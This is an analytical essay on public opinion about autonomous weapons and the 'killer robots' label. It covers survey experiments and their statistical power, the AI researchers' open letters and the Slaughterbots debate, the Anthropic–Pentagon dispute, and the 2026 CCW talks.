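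The label had no significant effect, and neither did the reminder across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others were, and the difference was larger when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter found this pattern only among the most devoted viewers. They concluded that Americans' opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves, and that casual exposure to killer robot films has little effect.

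Young and Carpenter randomized who got the film questions first, so the reminder probably did cause the extra opposition among fans. Their other result about fans is weaker, because they could not randomize who had grown up watching *Battlestar Galactica*. In the 2013 survey, opposition was highest among highly educated people who followed the news. If science fiction fans are more likely to be highly educated and follow the news, they might oppose autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to films.

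Their conclusion about the general public also goes a little further than the study design supports. Nearly everyone in both groups had been exposed to these films for decades, so comparing the groups could not detect any suspicion of armed machines that *The Terminator* had already spread across the country.

The 2013 and 2018 findings on the label may also rest on the same survey answers, since Young and Carpenter call the 2013 result "an earlier exploratory analysis" and both reports describe a sample of 1,000 Americans. It is safer to count the two findings as one test.

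### What a null result can hide

A real difference can be too small for a survey to detect, so a finding of no significant difference does not show that there is none. Researchers can calculate the smallest difference a survey could detect.

Suppose that researchers ask 500 people about "autonomous weapons" and 500 about "killer robots", and that 55% of each group would be opposed if the wording had no effect. Chance alone will still make the two groups differ a little. The typical size of this chance difference, the standard error, is

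$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3.1 percentage points. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which here is 6.2 points. An effect of exactly 6.2 points would pass that test only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. To have an 80% chance of passing, the real effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 9 points.

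The same arithmetic gives the chance of detecting smaller effects, and the number of people a researcher would need to detect them reliably.

| Real effect of the wording | Chance of detecting it with 500 people per group | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 16% | about 4,300 |
| 5 points | 36% | about 1,550 |
| 7 points | 60% | about 790 |
| 9 points | 82% | about 480 |

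Carpenter's survey was slightly less precise than its two groups of 500 people suggest. A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 3.1 points, but the university's press release gives 3.6 for Carpenter's survey. Polling companies weight some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the country, and this adds noise. A margin of 3.6 points corresponds to a simple random sample of about 740 people, or 370 in each group. The smallest effect that Carpenter had an 80% chance of detecting was therefore about 10 points.

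That was enough to test the accusation that campaigners had manufactured the public's fear. Opponents of the weapons outnumbered supporters by 29 points, and if the label had created that lead, the survey would almost certainly have detected it. But the survey could easily have missed a smaller effect that still mattered to campaigners, whether the label raised opposition from 55% to 59% or lowered it by four points by making the subject sound silly.

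An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a fifth of Americans are heavy viewers of science fiction, and a reminder of the films raises opposition among them by 15 points but has no effect on anyone else. Opposition across the whole sample would rise by only 3 points, and a survey with two groups of 500 would have about a one in six chance of detecting the change. Young and Carpenter's results roughly fit this pattern, with no significant effect overall and a clear one among fans.

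Small groups can also make an effect look larger than it is. In this example there are only 200 heavy viewers, 100 of whom get the reminder. The two groups of 100 must differ by about 14 points for the difference to count as significant, so any significant result will look large, even if the real effect is modest. A statistical model that uses everyone's level of viewing does better than this crude split. Still, the fan effect comes from one survey, and another might well find a weaker effect.

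### What changes people's minds

Information about accidents has a much larger effect than the label. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can use either a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit or one where a computer program decides. Participants said which drone they would prefer the commander to use.

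The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of five versions of the story, with about 200 people reading each. In the version with no information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. In another, past operations had shown that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. This doubled the odds that a participant would choose the autonomous drone, which works out to roughly 13% of people. When the piloted drone had a modestly higher risk of such mistakes, the odds rose another tenfold, and roughly 60% preferred the autonomous one. Raising the piloted drone's risk further had little additional effect.

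So a sentence about mistaken targets moved opinion by about 50 points, in groups less than half the size of Carpenter's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants had to choose one of two drones and could not refuse to strike. Someone who picks the safer drone may still want a treaty against it. Participants also had to accept the story's figures, and campaigners would dispute that any army can promise such accuracy. But the experiment shows that many people's opposition depends on a belief about accuracy that new evidence could change.

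A separate group of 300 Americans read the story without any risk figures. On average, they guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% chance of hitting the wrong target and the piloted one a 37% chance. Even people who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer the human pilot, so beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain this preference.

Films could still affect opinion by making people expect accidents. Rosendorf and his colleagues suggest that people distrust autonomous machines partly because popular culture has shown them so many robots going wrong. If so, *The Terminator* might influence people who don't believe in a robot uprising, even when nobody mentions the film. No survey described here tests this, but a researcher could show some participants a clip and then ask all of them to guess the drone's error rate.

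Other arguments had less effect. One version of the story added that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians, which addresses the campaign's worry that nobody would be accountable. This made no significant difference, though with about 200 people per group, the null result has the same weakness as Carpenter's. In another survey, most people agreed that it would be harder to hold someone responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they chose. The survey found only limited evidence that people who cared more about human dignity were more opposed.

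Most of this work used American respondents, who might have been unusually willing to approve of any weapon against Boko Haram because it is a terrorist group. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal* (2026), therefore repeated the exercise in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, with either a terrorist group or an aggressive state as the enemy. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, the institute behind the study, information about targeting risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect.

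Chinese respondents were more supportive than the others. The 2018 Ipsos poll also found more support for the weapons among Chinese respondents than among Americans (32% against 24%), although it found more opposition too (60% against 52%), because fewer Chinese respondents were undecided.

Research on older weapons indicates that names can matter as well as consequences, though these experiments might suggest otherwise. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes that varied at random in civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. Expected deaths mattered most. But when the other features were the same, people still preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, then cluster munitions, then chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They sometimes preferred a strike that would kill more people if it used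 a less disreputable weapon.

Autonomous weapons were not on the list, so their rank is unknown. The result suggests what a successful label might look like. The term "chemical weapon" now carries its own stigma, built up over a century of use, horror and law, and humanitarian disarmament campaigns try to give other weapons a similar stigma. In May 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been public for about three weeks, so Carpenter's survey could not have shown what the campaign's name would mean to people after decades of campaigning or a treaty.

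### Do science fiction fans fear AI?

Surveys of Americans have found that people who watch more science fiction tend to be more supportive of AI, and also of gene editing, therapeutic cloning and robotic space probes. If science fiction taught people to fear intelligent machines, we would expect its fans to be more wary of AI in general.

One explanation is that even a frightening film shows a technology working. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, helped create enthusiasm for the technology. Another is that people who like technology choose to watch films about it. Either explanation is compatible with Young and Carpenter's finding, since a viewer may like Commander Data and still not want an army to build an android that decides whom to shoot. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that seeing more robots on screen simply makes people more afraid of them.

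Nobody assigned the viewing at random in any of these surveys, which is also the weakness of Young and Carpenter's fan effect. Researchers can adjust for age, sex, education and politics, but not for everything that makes a person enjoy *Star Trek*.

In an online survey in January 2023, Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan asked 510 Indian adults whether popular culture had affected their views on regulating AI weapons, and 57% said yes. When asked how, half of the respondents said they did not know. Another 15% gave unusable answers, including text copied from websites and text that AI seemed to have written. In "From the Reel to the Real", a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Bode and Mohan call their findings on this point inconclusive.

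They also asked which kind of story had influenced people most. The most common choice, at 35%, was a hopeful one about smarter weapons that can attack and protect. Only 25% chose the story closest to *The Terminator*, in which a superintelligence overthrows its creators.

Many respondents named Indian films instead of American ones. A favourite was *Robot* (2010), known in Tamil as *Enthiran*, in which a scientist builds an android called Chitti to serve in the Indian army. A rival rebuilds Chitti with a malicious red chip, and Chitti raises an army of copies and fights government troops. In the sequel he returns to save the city. Indian audiences have a killer robot story as violent as Hollywood's, but in it much of the blame falls on a wicked scientist and the machine is eventually redeemed. India was the only country in the 2018 Ipsos poll where at least half of respondents supported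 autonomous weapons. That support can't safely be attributed to the films, because India's tense borders with Pakistan and China could also explain it.

The Indian survey was part of a larger study, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, in which Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. The hopeful story about better weapons was the most influential in all four countries. In Japan, 34% said none of the stories had influenced them. Among Americans, 51% said popular culture had affected their views on regulation.

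That last figure seems to conflict with Young and Carpenter's finding that reminding Americans about films had no overall effect, but the two surveys measured different things. Bode and her colleagues asked people to judge the influence of a lifetime of stories, while Young and Carpenter measured the effect of one extra reminder. People are also poor judges of what has shaped their opinions, and we can't tell from a "yes" whether the films made them want more regulation or less.

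### Words instead of pictures

Apart from the questions about films, these experiments varied only text, so they did not test the effect of pictures. Bode and her colleagues included pictures in their questionnaire, among them a humanoid killer robot and an autonomous drone, but they showed all of them to everyone and asked which best matched people's idea of AI weapons. The answers could show how people imagine these weapons, but not how a picture affects their opinions.

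The effect of the pictures would not be difficult to test. A researcher could randomly assign readers to see the same news article about the Geneva talks with a still from *The Terminator*, a photograph of a military drone, or no picture. Detecting a five-point difference between any two versions would take about 1,550 readers of each. Fiction can be tested the same way. In the three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in the political system, though most people would have predicted that they would.

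The published surveys were also poorly suited to testing the objection that the label makes a serious subject easy to belittle. They measured whether people opposed the weapons or supported a ban, but a person can do both and still find the subject faintly ridiculous. A better test of science-fictionalization would ask people, including military officers and diplomats, how soon they expect such weapons, how urgent they think a treaty is and whether they would take a campaigner seriously.

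Survey respondents read whatever the researcher gives them, so similar answers about "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons" do not show how many people would have chosen to read an article that used either term.

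## Slaughterbots and the alliance with AI researchers

AI researchers are the most impressive allies that opponents of autonomous weapons have won. Thousands of them called for a ban in 2015, two years before a few of them helped to make the film *Slaughterbots*. That order of events weakens the argument that vivid imagery builds coalitions, because this alliance is where the effect should have appeared.

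### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

Stuart Russell had the idea for the 2015 letter, according to GBH (2015), and the Future of Life Institute organised it. Russell and Toby Walsh presented it on 28 July at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires.

The letter, available in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), is sober and does not use the words "killer robots". Its example of an autonomous weapon is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria, and it explicitly excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The researchers feared an arms race that would end in cheap weapons suited to assassination and ethnic killing, and they also feared a public backlash against their field. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

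The Future of Life Institute (2015) eventually counted 20,171 signatures, of which 2,981, or about 15%, came from AI and robotics researchers. These researchers were a minority, but they included eminent figures such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, also counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories.

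The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter as "swelling the ranks" of its movement. It had good reason to be pleased, because a sceptical diplomat could dismiss a disarmament group's opinion about what machines will be able to do, but could hardly claim that Horvitz's views on AI came from films.

Some signatories also belonged to the movement concerned about catastrophic AI risk. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reported in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) that the signatories included its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price and its advisers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Russell. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

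People who ran companies signed a second letter in August 2017. Hot Air (2017) reported that it had 116 signatories, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, and that AI researchers in Canada and Australia made similar appeals that November. The Canadians wrote that weapons without meaningful human control "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line".

Some of these people may have first heard about the issue because of the phrase "killer robots", which campaigners had been using for nearly three years when the first letter appeared. But the reasons in the letter are about arms races and the reputation of AI research, and Russell and Walsh launched it at a professional conference. The safest conclusion is that the campaign's name did not put these researchers off, although critics had warned that it would stop serious people from taking part.

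### Famous names

The press was more interested in the celebrities than in the researchers. Fortune's headline on the first letter was *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, although Huddleston (2015) noted in the story that Musk's was "one of many names". Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* described the signatories as led by Hawking and "noted AI doomsayer Elon Musk". Even Peter Asaro, a founder of the robot arms control committee ICRAC, mentioned the "celebrities of science and the technology industry" early in his Scientific American essay supporting the letter, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

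Journalists also added the imagery that the researchers had left out. Vice called the letter a ban on "evil robots" before correcting itself with the official wording. Future Timeline's *Autonomous weapons* (2015) illustrated the news with a stock picture labelled "mech killer robot", though the site is run by hobbyists and may not be typical of the press.

The first letter was a plain text with famous signatories, and it got coverage around the world, so it gives a rough idea of what fame can do without a vivid film. There is no equally prominent case of a vivid film without famous backers. *Slaughterbots* had Musk, a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and Space.com's headline, which survives in Slashdot's *Musk-Backed 'Slaughterbots' Video Will Warn the UN About Killer Microdrones*, put his name before the film's.

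Musk's fame also made his involvement an easy target for critics. *Slaughterbots* (2018), a hostile Mind Matters essay by the engineer Robert J. Marks, dismissed his support with an insult about his thinking.

### The film

The Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots* with Russell, who appears at the end to ask viewers to support a ban. In the film, a cheerful executive presents a tiny drone that recognises a chosen person's face and kills them with an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then release swarms of these drones, which kill student activists and US senators from one party. The authorities cannot say who is responsible, and frightened people stay indoors.

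The film came out in November 2017, during the first meeting of the CCW's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. By 22 December it had more than 2 million views and had led to dozens of news stories, according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of Paul Scharre's article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. That is a large audience for an arms control film, but view counts don't show who watched to the end or whether anyone changed their mind, and nobody appears to have tested the film in a survey experiment.

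*Slaughterbots* gave people a new word. Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry* records an American presidential candidate using it in his 2020 campaign.

*Slaughterbots* is useful for judging killer robot imagery because it is vivid but not about humanoid robots. Its drones also obey their users, whereas the machines in *The Terminator* rebel. The film was still accused of being science fiction, which suggests that the metal skeleton is not the only problem with the press's favourite pictures.

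Critics still associated *Slaughterbots* with science fiction. Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction". Callender (2017) made a similar comparison in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. He began by describing the plot and asking whether it was the trailer for a new science fiction blockbuster. He called the film "sensationalist" and part of a "multimedia shock campaign", which included a website for the fictional arms company. He also accused the campaigners of timing the release to coincide with the Geneva meeting, though there is nothing improper about releasing a campaign film when diplomats are discussing the subject.

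Both critics nevertheless accepted that the technology was real. Callender wrote that the technologies in the film were already available, and gave this as a reason a ban would fail. Nobody would say that about the technologies in *The Terminator*. Critics could still see a realistic film as fantasy, but they had to argue about how people would use the machines rather than whether anyone could build them.

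Callender's own legal argument is weaker. He wrote that the drones "appeared to display both distinction and proportionality", two requirements of the laws of war, because they killed only the people their controllers had selected. But he had just defined distinction as telling military targets from civilians, and the film's victims are students and politicians, so killing them accurately does not show distinction. He was more convincing when he said that the film's real villains are human. That also makes the film an awkward fit for the campaign's case, since a viewer might conclude that the world needs better policing of terrorists.

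### Scharre against Russell

Scharre thought *Slaughterbots* worked well as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument. His complaint about its effect on debate was that slick production hid the film's leaps of logic. In the passages that Marks quotes in Mind Matters, he lists four assumptions that he considered questionable at best:

- governments will mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
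- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He called the film's portrayal of helplessness a "farce", because the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones. He wrote that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also thought a ban would do little about terrorists, who could adapt hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons whatever governments agreed. This is consistent with his doubts about large attacks, since many groups could obtain a few improvised drones, but thousands of purpose-built ones would normally require a state.

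Russell and colleagues from the Future of Life Institute replied in *IEEE Spectrum* with "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'". Their main point, excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was that a small group could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of weapons that need no supervision, and they called this an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". With other weapons, the number of people available limits the number of attacks, because a rifle needs a soldier and a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot. They also pointed out that manufacturers were already mass-producing a small lethal drone, the Switchblade.

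Scale is the most important disagreement between them, and Russell is partly right about it. Autonomy removes one limit on the size of an attack, the need for pilots, but an attacker is still limited by having to obtain, transport and prepare the weapons.

In his final contribution, CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technologically feasible but disagreed about how institutions would respond. He also acknowledged worrying evidence from the previous few weeks, when armed groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted more attacks of this kind.

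The exchange is some evidence against the idea that the film damaged serious debate. The film drew a well-informed critic into a public argument, which made the remaining disagreement clearer. Not all specialists shared Scharre's scepticism. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a small drone company, ended an article for Lawfare with the words "I fear the slaughterbots are coming". But he wanted governments to pay for research into defences, and did not adopt the main remedy proposed by the film's makers.

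### What the drone wars have shown

Events since 2018 have tested several of the claims in this exchange. Governments have mass-produced drones. Ferguson (2025) cites President Zelenskyy's plan for Ukraine to produce one million in 2024, and *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports Vladimir Putin saying that Russia had made 1.5 million in a year. These totals include unarmed drones and models much larger than those in the film. Even so, anyone who doubted in 2017 that states would want huge numbers of small drones was wrong.

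Scharre's narrower claim, that governments would not build such drones as weapons of mass destruction, has held up better. Armies use them mostly against other armies, though a UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian operators had deliberately killed civilians with drones in the Kherson region. Those killings resemble the film more closely than they resemble anything Scharre described, but human pilots carried out the attacks one at a time.

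Both sides were partly right about defences. Ferguson also cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, which shows that drones can be stopped in large numbers. Troops in Ukraine now hang nets over roads, which makes Scharre's point about chicken wire more plausible. Yet both armies keep sending drones because enough of them get through, and people can't stay under nets all the time.

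Full autonomy, the film's central premise, is further from ordinary practice. Choussat (2026) thinks the technology for small, fully autonomous weapons mostly exists already and writes of their "looming arrival". But he also explains in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* that humans still pilot most small drones directly and that software takes over, if at all, for the last part of the attack. The main reason is that machines struggle to tell friend from enemy when the enemy is trying to deceive them. True swarms, whose members coordinate with one another, are rarer than headlines imply. After the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected to reporters using the word "swarms" for drones that were simply numerous.

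Terrorists and other armed groups have used drones, as both sides expected. Russell told Breaking Defense about small bombs dropped by Islamic State and an attempt to assassinate Venezuela's president with two drones. He also said that Switzerland's defence department had built some weapons like those in the film and found that they worked. This supports the claim that such weapons are feasible, although Russell was describing the test secondhand. None of these examples comes close to the massacres in the film, and Scharre's doubt that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks still looks reasonable.

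### Why work on weapons if you fear superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute's work on weapons puzzled some people who shared its worry about existential risk from AI, since a superintelligent system would not need anyone to build it an army. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Institute, answered them with three reasons in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020).

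The most distinctive argument is that autonomous weapons are an early test of whether governments can control dangerous AI at all. With both these weapons and more powerful AI, rivals fear coming second, militaries keep secrets, and the systems may behave in ways their makers did not expect. The danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. Aguirre thought weapons were the easier problem, since the public disliked them, few companies yet profited from them and most AI researchers opposed an arms race. In a poll for the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, researchers had supported avoiding such a race more than any other principle. An agreement on weapons would give governments some practice and a precedent for agreeing on more powerful systems.

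His second reason was Russell's point about scale. The third was that autonomous weapons might start or escalate a war between nuclear powers, especially if opposing machines reacted to each other faster than people could intervene.

Aguirre used simple arithmetic to show why even a small risk of escalation would matter. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines would save the lives of $N$ soldiers in a war but raise the probability that the war turned nuclear from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and that a nuclear war would kill $M$ people. The change would cost more lives than it saved, on average, if

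$$(p_2 - p_1)M > N.$$

Aguirre put $M$ at 1 to 7 billion. If $N$ is 50,000 and $M$ is 1 billion, an increase of 1 in 20,000 would cancel the benefit.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on whether the weapons would raise or lower the probability of nuclear war. Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier, had already argued that they could lower it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that governments can compensate each other more easily for wrecked machines than for dead soldiers, so a clash between machines might be easier to settle peacefully. If he is right, the same formula gives an equally strong argument for autonomous weapons.

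Bogosian also thought the moral case against autonomous weapons relied on a romantic idea of how soldiers kill. In his artillery unit, one person requested fire, another checked the coordinates and a third passed the angle to the guns, and nobody considered whether each killing was right. He expected military AI to face stricter safety requirements than other AI, and thought that meeting them might produce methods civilian developers could use. He disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the US Army.

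When Aguirre's essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI catastrophe write, some readers doubted that the test would teach governments much. One thought companies might well develop the most powerful AI for science or business, where a weapons treaty would have little relevance. This reader also thought requiring a human in the loop would achieve little if the human just pressed "confirm", and worried that a bad treaty would use up goodwill. Aguirre replied that successful agreements tend to make later ones easier. He added that if he ever had to choose, a treaty on powerful AI would clearly be more important.

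Another reader objected to the Institute's methods. "Viral campaigns with satirical videos and dramatic presentation" gave this reader no confidence that its staff had asked whether regulation was a good idea. The reader argued that if the Institute seemed untrustworthy on weapons, governments and experts might trust it less on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is one commenter's view, but it is direct testimony that *Slaughterbots* made at least one potential ally more suspicious, someone who was already worried about AI and might have been expected to like the film.

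The early test has not gone well. Aguirre had called autonomous weapons the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to achieve a success in coordination, but six years later they had not opened treaty negotiations. Autonomous weapons may never have been an easy case, but if they were, the prospects for governing more powerful AI look worse.

The two causes also have less common ground among the public than among activists. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were somewhat more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may also think their country can't do without it.

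### From researchers to companies

The Future of Life Institute itself stayed with the cause. Its *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) still presented weapons governance as "norm setting for global AI issues", and by then the Institute had invited Scharre onto its podcast despite his criticism of the film. Tegmark, its president, was still commenting on the Geneva talks in November 2026.

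Other researchers seem to have lost interest. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complained that autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with the risks of superintelligent AI. This is an unusual version of the distraction hypothesis, in which killer robots are the neglected problem. They did not measure the shift in attention, but they work in the field and would probably have noticed one. They had also given up on the ban demanded in the 2015 letter. In slides for a machine learning conference, Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that it would be best if "killer robots" had never existed, but that they were now too numerous and too useful for governments to accept a ban. They recommended limits instead.

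The best-known protest inside technology companies was against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be "in the business of war". Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons helped the protest when members of ICRAC organised a letter of support from academics. But Maven was an aid to human analysts, not an autonomous weapon, and the employees objected to any military work that might help to kill people, whether or not a human made the decision.

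Google withdrew its promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the announcement. He could still support a ban on autonomous weapons, because the promise had covered other weapons too. But having the head of an AI laboratory sign the letter had not kept his company out of the weapons business permanently.

A clearer test came in 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in his department's systems a "significant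 supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Reports differ on what Anthropic had refused to allow. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company banned all "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses. But in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive named only two prohibited uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said the company had never objected to particular military operations (Amodei, 2026). The court described the same two prohibitions. It also found that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, so Fortune may have been describing the stricter terms that applied to everyone else.

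Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds, saying that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" and that the necessary guardrails did not exist yet. He offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were "vital to the defense of democracy", and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

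No supporter of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could have written that, because the campaign objects even to weapons that work perfectly. Amodei's position is closer to Arkin's moratorium. Amodei did write that autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, which resembles an argument in *Losing Humanity*, but he never mentioned the campaign, the open letters, *Slaughterbots* or meaningful human control.

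The campaign may have influenced Anthropic indirectly, since after more than a decade of argument, "fully autonomous weapons" were an obvious thing for a company to restrict. But the Pentagon's 2012 directive had also treated such weapons as a special category, so Anthropic could have chosen the same restriction without the campaign.

In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The judges ruled on whether the department could lawfully exclude Claude as a security risk, not on whether autonomous weapons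 are acceptable.

Anthropic's position on weapons was close to public opinion. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the six military uses of AI in all nine countries, and respondents were much less troubled by the others. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal could not have influenced them.

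## Thirteen years of weapons talks compared with earlier bans

Polls in dozens of countries have found that people dislike fully autonomous weapons, but after 13 years of talks there is still no treaty on them. Campaigners won a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995 and one on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 without using science fiction imagery. Some scholars cite these bans to argue that the killer robots campaign chose the wrong strategy and that its imagery is part of the problem.

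### From expert meetings to a stalemate

The UN took up autonomous weapons in 2013. In a report to the Human Rights Council that summer, Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked every state to declare a moratorium on them. Later that year governments made their first statements about the weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and in November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an expert meeting on them in 2014.

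The CCW held informal expert meetings in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016, where delegates mostly learned about the technology, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020). It then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. The group had a higher status but little authority, because governments kept asking it to discuss the weapons and report back rather than prepare negotiations. In November 2019 governments asked it to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework", which Rosert and Sauer count as a minimal step forward. Campaigners complained that the talks were "going slow and aiming low". A conference in 2021 kept the group going without opening negotiations.

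Supporters of new rules did much better at the UN General Assembly in New York. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. The United States voted for both, although it has never supported a ban. The resolutions only asked for reports and consultations, so countries could vote for them without taking on any legal obligations.

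The General Assembly can decide by majority, but the CCW requires consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a proposal. Any deal was therefore likely to rest on "a low common denominator", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Every few years the CCW's members hold a review conference, where they can start work on a new protocol, an additional treaty attached to the convention. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged them to do so at the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting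 them.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), citing Politico. Delegates kept meeting informally to get around the Russian veto, and announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

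The member states agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate. The talks do not cover decision-support systems.

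The word "elaborate" is a smaller concession than it sounds. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution creating a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a treaty. Supporters of binding rules lost more by failing to get the words "legally binding" into the decision.

Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Two unnamed EU diplomats, both on one side of the argument, told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted such rules. Some European governments took positions in between. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol. Stanciuc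 also reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing.

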